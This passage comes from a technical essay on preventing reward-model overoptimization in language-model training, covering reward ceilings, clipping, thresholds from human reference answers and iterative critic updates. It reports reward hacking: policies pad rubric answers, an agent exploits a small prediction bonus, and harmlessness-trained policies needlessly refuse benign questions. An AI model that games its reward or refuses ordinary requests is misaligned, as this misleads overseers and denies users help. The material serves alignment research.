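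A hard ceiling works better here because all five outputs would get exactly the same reward, so their advantages would be zero. But if four outputs exceed the ceiling and one falls short by a hundredth of a point, normalization gives that one an advantage of −2.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how much damage this can do. An agent in a text-based household game earned 10 points for completing a task, plus a small bonus for predicting what it would see next. The bonus could change a game's total by at most 0.1. When every attempt in a group failed, most of the remaining differences in reward came from the bonus, and normalization scaled them up to full size. The agent learned to stay where its surroundings were predictable, and its success rate fell to about zero. Making the bonus ten times smaller did not help, but removing the division by the standard deviation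 restored normal performance.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Pref-GRPO* that small differences between scores cause a similar problem in image generation. They replaced each image's score with its win rate, the share of the other images in its group that a judge considered worse. On a test of how well images matched their descriptions, their method scored 69.5, compared with 63.6 for the best ordinary critic. Win rates stay between 0 and 1 but have no fixed reference, because a group's average win rate is one half however good the images are. The method also used a different critic, so the gain doesn't show how much bounding the reward helped.

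### Rewards with a built-in maximum

Rubric rewards have an upper limit, since an answer can't meet more than all of the criteria. This limit hasn't prevented overoptimization. In the experiments described earlier, Mahmoud and colleagues also tracked which criteria the policy had newly learned to satisfy. On medical questions with a weak training judge, the share of these criteria that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent. With a strong training judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

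A maximum reward has no effect on a policy whose scores stay well below it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on medical rubrics. The model's score for covering the rubric criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, while its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria. If a physician's answer had covered more than 32 percent of the rubric, capping the reward at that answer's score would have made no difference either.

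The problem here was how the reward added up the criteria. Mentioning an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), about 90 percent of the weight in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics was likewise on criteria that reward including something. A policy can satisfy many of these criteria by writing more.

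Grouping the same criteria into all-or-nothing sets recovered about a third of the lost quality. Adding conditions that void a whole set, such as delaying urgent care, raised the physician score to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0. Like the sum of log-sigmoids, this approach is meant to stop easy gains in one respect from making up for a failure in another. The physician score was still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

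### Correcting the highest scores

A ceiling discards the critic's ranking of the best outputs, which is a loss if the ranking can be repaired. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why this ranking matters. In its model, true quality and proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and training reweights outputs by exp(score/β). The top tenth of scores receives 15 percent of the probability when β = 1 and 86 percent when β = 0.05.

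Suppose the critic ranks the best 40 percent of outputs in reverse order. Very strong optimization then yields a quality of 0.6. Capping the critic's scores at the 60th percentile makes those outputs tie, which raises the expected quality to 0.8. With a critic that ranked them correctly, optimization would reach 1.0.

Zhang and colleagues used excellent responses, written by stronger models, to improve the critic. A language model compared two of the best responses to each prompt and added rubric criteria that distinguished them. On medical questions, the trained policy's win rate against a stronger version of the same model rose from 21.7 percent with the initial rubrics to 34.4 percent with the most refined ones. Overoptimization started later but still occurred. The rubrics' accuracy on pairs of high-quality answers rose only from 40.3 to 47.9 percent, with ties counted as errors.

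Baldo and colleagues instead corrected the critic during training. Every five steps, a language model looked for bad habits in the outputs the critic favoured, such as starting most replies with "Okay", and wrote a penalty for each one it found. A judge subtracted half a point for each penalized habit in an output. Quality ended at 3.80 on counselling and 60.5 on creative writing. The runs without penalties peaked at 3.69 and 58.9, so stopping them at any point would have given lower quality.

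## Choosing the reference examples and the threshold, and what the limit costs

Someone has to choose a number for every limit described so far. *MONA* (2025), which proposes a training method to prevent reward hacking, points out that with quantilizers it is hard to choose the right trusted distribution and to decide how far into its top end an agent may go. The same two problems arise in choosing reference examples and a score threshold.

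### Human or model examples

The main reason to use human answers as reference examples is that their quality does not depend on the critic. But they are expensive, and they differ from a model's outputs in ways that can change the critic's score without changing the quality.

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) shows that critics can react strongly to style. Critics trained on two collections of human preferences, one of which contains answers from 21 chatbots, strongly favoured the writing of particular chatbots. People also preferred those chatbots on average, but the critics did much worse on unseen comparisons where a usually less popular chatbot gave the better answer. They also relied too heavily on length when judging unseen answers. Concise human answers could therefore score lower than equally good chatbot answers, which would make the limit too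 strict.

A developer can easily collect many model answers for each prompt, but people have to check them before anyone can trust them. If the developer selects them with the critic, the critic's errors carry over into the reference data. A reasonable compromise is to sample answers from the base policy and keep those that people approve without seeing the scores. These references match the policy's style, though they can't be better than the best answers the base policy writes.

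### Examples the critic has already seen

Reference examples should also be kept out of the critic's training data. Suppose a demonstration appears in one training comparison and wins it. The loss on that comparison is 0.049 if the demonstration scores 3 points above the other answer, and 0.002 if it scores 6 points above. Training can always reduce the loss by widening the gap, whatever the real difference in quality. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) proves that a critic trained this way approaches the true scores as the number of comparisons grows without limit, but that with limited data its loss on new comparisons can be arbitrarily large.

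The technical report on Cohere's language model *Command A* (2025) describes reward models that memorized so much that their performance collapsed when Cohere trained them on the same data a second time. For its most trusted comparisons, Cohere also set the target probability of the preferred answer at 0.999, so the loss is lowest when the preferred answer scores 6.9 points above the other, even if people would find the two answers fairly close.

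Verhoeven and colleagues measured memorization by training the same critic on 25 random subsets of the data, with each comparison included in 20 subsets and missing from five. The more strongly people had preferred one answer, the more confident the critic became when the comparison was in its training data. When the comparison was missing, the strength of the preference made little difference except at the extremes. People strongly prefer a good demonstration to a weak model output, so training on that comparison is especially likely to inflate the demonstration's score.

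The distortion can also give too low a score to a demonstration that lost its comparisons. Because the team measured gaps between answers, their results don't show how much of the change came from raising the preferred answer's own score.

Inflated scores make the limit too loose. In the earlier example with the weaker critic, true quality peaks at a score of 2.4. If memorization raises the threshold from 2.4 to 3.6, the halting rule loses a quarter of the possible gain, and at 4.8 it loses all of it.

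The remedy is to set the reference examples aside before training the critic, along with every other answer to the same prompts. Verhoeven and colleagues held out all the data from a given user, because a critic can also learn individual tastes. A developer can check for inflated scores by scoring a second set of demonstrations that the critic did train on. If these score clearly higher than the held-out set, memorization is the likely cause.

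### One threshold for all prompts or one for each

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns against treating a critic's raw scores as absolute, because their zero point can differ between prompts. The following example shows how such a difference affects a pooled threshold. The base policy can give four equally likely answers to each of two prompts, and the critic's scores are 4 points lower on the hard prompt.

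| Answer | True quality | Score on the easy prompt | Score on the hard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.2 | 2 | −2 |
| Fair | 0.6 | 4 | 0 |
| Good | 0.9 | 5 | 1 |
| Overrated | 0 | 7 | 3 |

Each prompt's trusted example scores the same as its good answer, so the two reference scores are 5 and 1, and their average is 3. The next table shows the true quality that best-of-n reaches when n is very large.

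| Rule and threshold | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion, pooled threshold of 3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Exclusion, separate thresholds | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Clipping, pooled threshold of 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Clipping, separate thresholds | 0.45 | 0.45 |

On the easy prompt, the pooled threshold is so strict that exclusion leaves only the poor answer. On the hard prompt, it is so loose that both rules return the overrated answer.

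Setting a separate threshold for each prompt requires a trusted example for each one, which is feasible in training but not for the questions that users will ask later. A single example also gives a noisy threshold. If the scores of human answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point, one answer's score will be more than a point from the average about a third of the time. Averaging the scores of four answers halves the typical error.

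When a prompt has no trusted example, the developer can estimate its threshold from trusted examples on other prompts. For each trusted example, the developer subtracts the base policy's average score on the same prompt, then pools the differences and adds the typical difference to the base average for the new prompt. In the example, the base averages are 4.5 and 0.5, and each trusted example scores 0.5 above its base average, so this method gives the correct thresholds of 5 and 1. If the critic's scores are also more spread out on some prompts than on others, it is safer to use percentiles among the base policy's outputs.

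Kalayci and colleagues use such a percentile to convert each score v into an estimated chance that a user would accept the answer:

acceptance = min(2σ(v − κ), 1)

Here κ is the 99th percentile of the model's own scores on the prompt. The acceptance rate is 0.54 for an answer scoring 1 point below κ and 1 for every answer at or above κ. This is a smoothed clipping rule with a separate threshold for each prompt.

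*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) derives a different threshold for each prompt. In its model, the best threshold is the only point where a steadily decreasing function equals zero. A developer can find it by bisection, repeatedly testing the middle of a range and keeping the half that contains the zero.

Centring and percentiles can't show how much better people are than the model on a given prompt. A human answer might be at the 50th percentile of the model's outputs for a thank-you note and above the 99.9th for a difficult proof, so a percentile pooled across prompts would be wrong for both.

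### Mean or high quantile

The halting rule controls an average, so the average reference score is a natural threshold for it. The exclusion rule limits individual outputs, so it usually needs a higher threshold. It would discard half of the trusted examples themselves if the threshold were their median score. A threshold at their 95th percentile would discard only 5 percent of them but let through more outputs that the critic overrates.

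The right quantile also depends on n. If a policy's scores had the same distribution as the trusted examples' scores, the best of 20 outputs would still exceed the 95th percentile 64 percent of the time. Reducing that to 5 percent would require a threshold at about the 99.7th percentile.

*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) makes the same kind of correction to a minimum score for accepting an answer. It collects scores on hard prompts, for which the model rarely produces an acceptable answer, and raises the minimum as n grows. Suppose 90 percent of answers to hard prompts fall below the original minimum. Then 10 answers would all fall below it only 35 percent of the time. For all 10 to fall below the minimum 90 percent of the time, it has to rise to about the 99th percentile.

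High quantiles are difficult to estimate from a small sample. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the error. For m independent reference scores, let F(s) be the true share of reference scores at or below s, and let F_m(s) be the share in the sample. Then

P(largest gap between F_m and F > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(log 40 / (2m)). With 95 percent confidence, the sample distribution is within this distance of the true one everywhere.

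| Reference scores | Largest error in the share below any score |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 |

With 100 examples, the sample median could therefore be anywhere from the true 36th percentile to the 64th. Because the bound covers every score at once, the developer can look at the whole distribution before choosing a threshold. If they fix the quantile in advance, they can calculate a narrower range. For example, with 200 scores, the sample 95th percentile is between the true 91st and 97th percentiles with 95 percent confidence, whereas under the general bound we could say only that it is above the 85th.

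A sample alone can't give a reliable estimate of a percentile outside its range. The highest of 200 scores falls below the true 99.7th percentile more than half the time. Kalayci and colleagues estimate high percentiles by fitting a curve to the scores above the median, which takes fewer samples but relies on an assumption about the shape of the tail.

The inequality also assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the prompts the system will receive. A hundred answers by five writers are less informative than answers by a hundred different writers, and examples about cooking don't show what a good legal answer scores, no matter how many there are.

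The critic's reliability can set a second limit. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats a critic's scores as reliable only within the range where the team had checked the critic's predictions against human choices. If the 95th percentile of the reference scores is above that range, the top of the range is a safer threshold.

### One critic or several

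A single score doesn't control every quality of an output. Score matching, for example, produced overlong summaries. The score can also be wrong about the quality it is supposed to measure. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports that policies trained heavily for harmlessness refused to answer questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The training critic rewarded these refusals, while a held-out critic penalized them.

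A pooled threshold might not catch a needless refusal. The trusted examples for a harmlessness critic would include proper refusals of dangerous requests, so a needless refusal could have a typical score. Comparing the refusal with a human answer about yogurt would help if the critic scores the refusal higher than that answer. A second critic offers another chance to catch the problem.

As with the story judges described earlier, tests on held-out comparisons don't reliably identify the most robust critic. In one set of 44-million-parameter critics in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, the critic with the worst validation loss did not overoptimize, while some with lower losses did. This supports using several critics. Each would need its own reference scores because their scales differ.

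Each extra critic also makes the combined limit stricter. If an output must stay below the 95th percentile of the reference scores on all five critics, the rule could reject up to 25 percent of the trusted examples. Raising each threshold to the 99th percentile lowers that maximum to 5 percent, but requires many more examples.

### Does the limit hold a system at human quality?

The main objection to stopping at human scores is that it may keep a system near human quality. People can often recognize a better answer than they could write, so a critic trained on their choices can train a policy to produce better answers than the demonstrations. Stopping at a fixed human threshold probably sacrifices more quality as critics improve.

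Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues against two related methods, quantilizers and satisficers (which take the first action that exceeds a threshold). It argues that they restrict an agent's planning and execution uniformly, which significantly reduces performance, and concludes that "we do not expect it will be a cost-effective safety mitigation".

This is only a forecast. The same report notes that most methods of limiting optimization have not been tested in frontier systems. The main exception is MONA's method, which rewards each step according to an overseer's approval instead of its later results. Three replies to the objection seem worth considering.

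A developer can get better examples by collecting several expert answers and keeping the best. If the answers' quality is normally distributed, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Experts can also revise model drafts, which may produce better answers than the experts or the model would write alone. But somebody has to judge which answers are best without relying on the critic, and this is hardest on the tasks where a system might surpass people.

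The developer can also raise the threshold in stages, for example from the median to the 75th percentile, and continue only if human ratings improve. *Embedded Agency* warns that loosening a quantilizer's limit this way seems to improve performance until a failure that may be sudden. The danger is greater with few ratings, because a moderate decline could go unnoticed. A win rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points with 100 ratings and about 5 points with 400.

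The third reply, which has the best evidence, is to apply the limit only where the critic is unreliable. In Gui and colleagues' public data, the top-ranked answers were worse than average in six of 65 combinations of task and critic. Capping n where their check found a problem raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points in those six combinations and by 0.85 points across all 65, so essentially all of the improvement came from the six. One of the unreliable critics had 340 billion parameters, so a large critic can still be unreliable.

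Finding those six combinations required labels of true quality. A measure based only on the spread of the top scores did worse than chance at predicting where a cap would help. This suggests that reference scores alone would also predict poorly where a limit is needed, though the team did not test them.

Another option is to make the critic pessimistic and then optimize against it without a limit. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, argue that limits on distance from the base policy rule out good policies along with bad ones. After ordinary training, they lower the critic's scores for the outputs that best-of-n selects, relative to reference outputs, while keeping the critic consistent with human comparisons. The reference outputs usually come from a model trained to imitate the dataset. The method resembles the conservative training of critics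 for molecule and protein design, but it uses best-of-n instead of gradient ascent.

On Reddit summaries, best-of-n with the cautious critic beat the human-written summary 39.2 percent of the time, up from 32.0 percent with the original critic. Policies trained against the cautious critic without a KL penalty also performed well, despite moving far from the dataset. Better outputs can still score higher than the reference outputs under the cautious critic, so it doesn't limit outputs to human quality, although best-of-n didn't reach that quality in this experiment.

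### Updating the critic in rounds

A developer can also stop when the current critic is no longer useful, improve it, and continue optimizing. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) optimize a policy until true quality begins to fall, collect new expert feedback on the policy's outputs, update the critic, and repeat.

They tested this on two tasks. The 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment experiments. Each model also served as its own critic. Larger Claude models stood in for human experts and gave both scores and written feedback.

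In the cheaper version, the critic's weights stayed fixed and only its grading instructions changed. Every 50 training steps, the team checked 100 expert-graded outputs for a decline in quality. In the other version, they fine-tuned the critic on the experts' assessments at regular intervals. The table shows how much of the improvement from training directly on expert scores each method achieved, and how many fewer expert-graded samples it needed.

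| Critic | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 8% | 39% |
| New instructions | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer samples | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned | about 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

New instructions helped Qwen3-8B considerably, but almost all of the gain came before the second update. In later rounds, the critic's scores were close to their maximum even after an update, which would have left little room for a useful threshold. For Haiku, new instructions were no better than the original critic.

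Fine-tuning worked much better, but only when the critic learned to write out its assessment. A critic trained to give just a number led to overoptimization within 200 steps in every round. Most reward models give just a number, so updating them may help less than the table suggests. The experiments also covered only two tasks, with one or two runs per method and no human experts.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* compares ways to carry information from one round to the next. In its simulations, each of four rounds added comparisons for 1,000 instructions, which a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled. Retraining the critic on all the comparisons collected so far worked better than using only the newest ones or a fixed-size sample. Averaging the critics from different rounds did not clearly improve on using the latest one. In the first round, the average gold score fell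 below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, while in the fourth it stayed positive.

Both studies found that overoptimization is hard to reverse. In the simulations, policies that continued from the previous round's policy never recovered after overoptimizing a second time, even with a better critic. Stopping too late can therefore do more harm than stopping too early. Although neither study tried it, a reference score could be a low-effort way to limit optimization between expert checks, which used much of the sample budget in the lower-budget version of Ye and Benton's experiment.

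Each update also changes what a typical score means. The new critic has its own zero and its own scale, so the developer must score the trusted examples again. Here is how the average scores might develop:

| Stage | Trusted examples | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| First critic, before optimization | 2 | 0 |
| First critic, after optimization | 2 | 2 |
| Second critic, same policy | 5 | 3.5 |
| Second critic, after optimization | 5 | 5 |
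| Third critic, same policy | 1 | 1.6 |

The first critic rated the optimized policy as highly as the trusted examples. The second critic, trained on new comparisons that included the policy's outputs, rated it 1.5 points lower, so optimization could continue. With the old threshold of 2, the halting rule would have allowed no further training.

The sizes of these gaps are not comparable between critics because, as Wahi points out, the gap between proxy score and true quality depends on the proxy's units and zero point. The iterated simulations therefore standardize the scores first. The reference examples must stay out of every round's training data, or their scores will gradually inflate.

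By the third round, the policy scores above the trusted examples before any further optimization. If fresh human comparisons confirm that its outputs are better, stopping at the old examples' scores now prevents further improvement. To continue under the same rule, the developer needs new examples, such as policy outputs that people preferred to the demonstrations.
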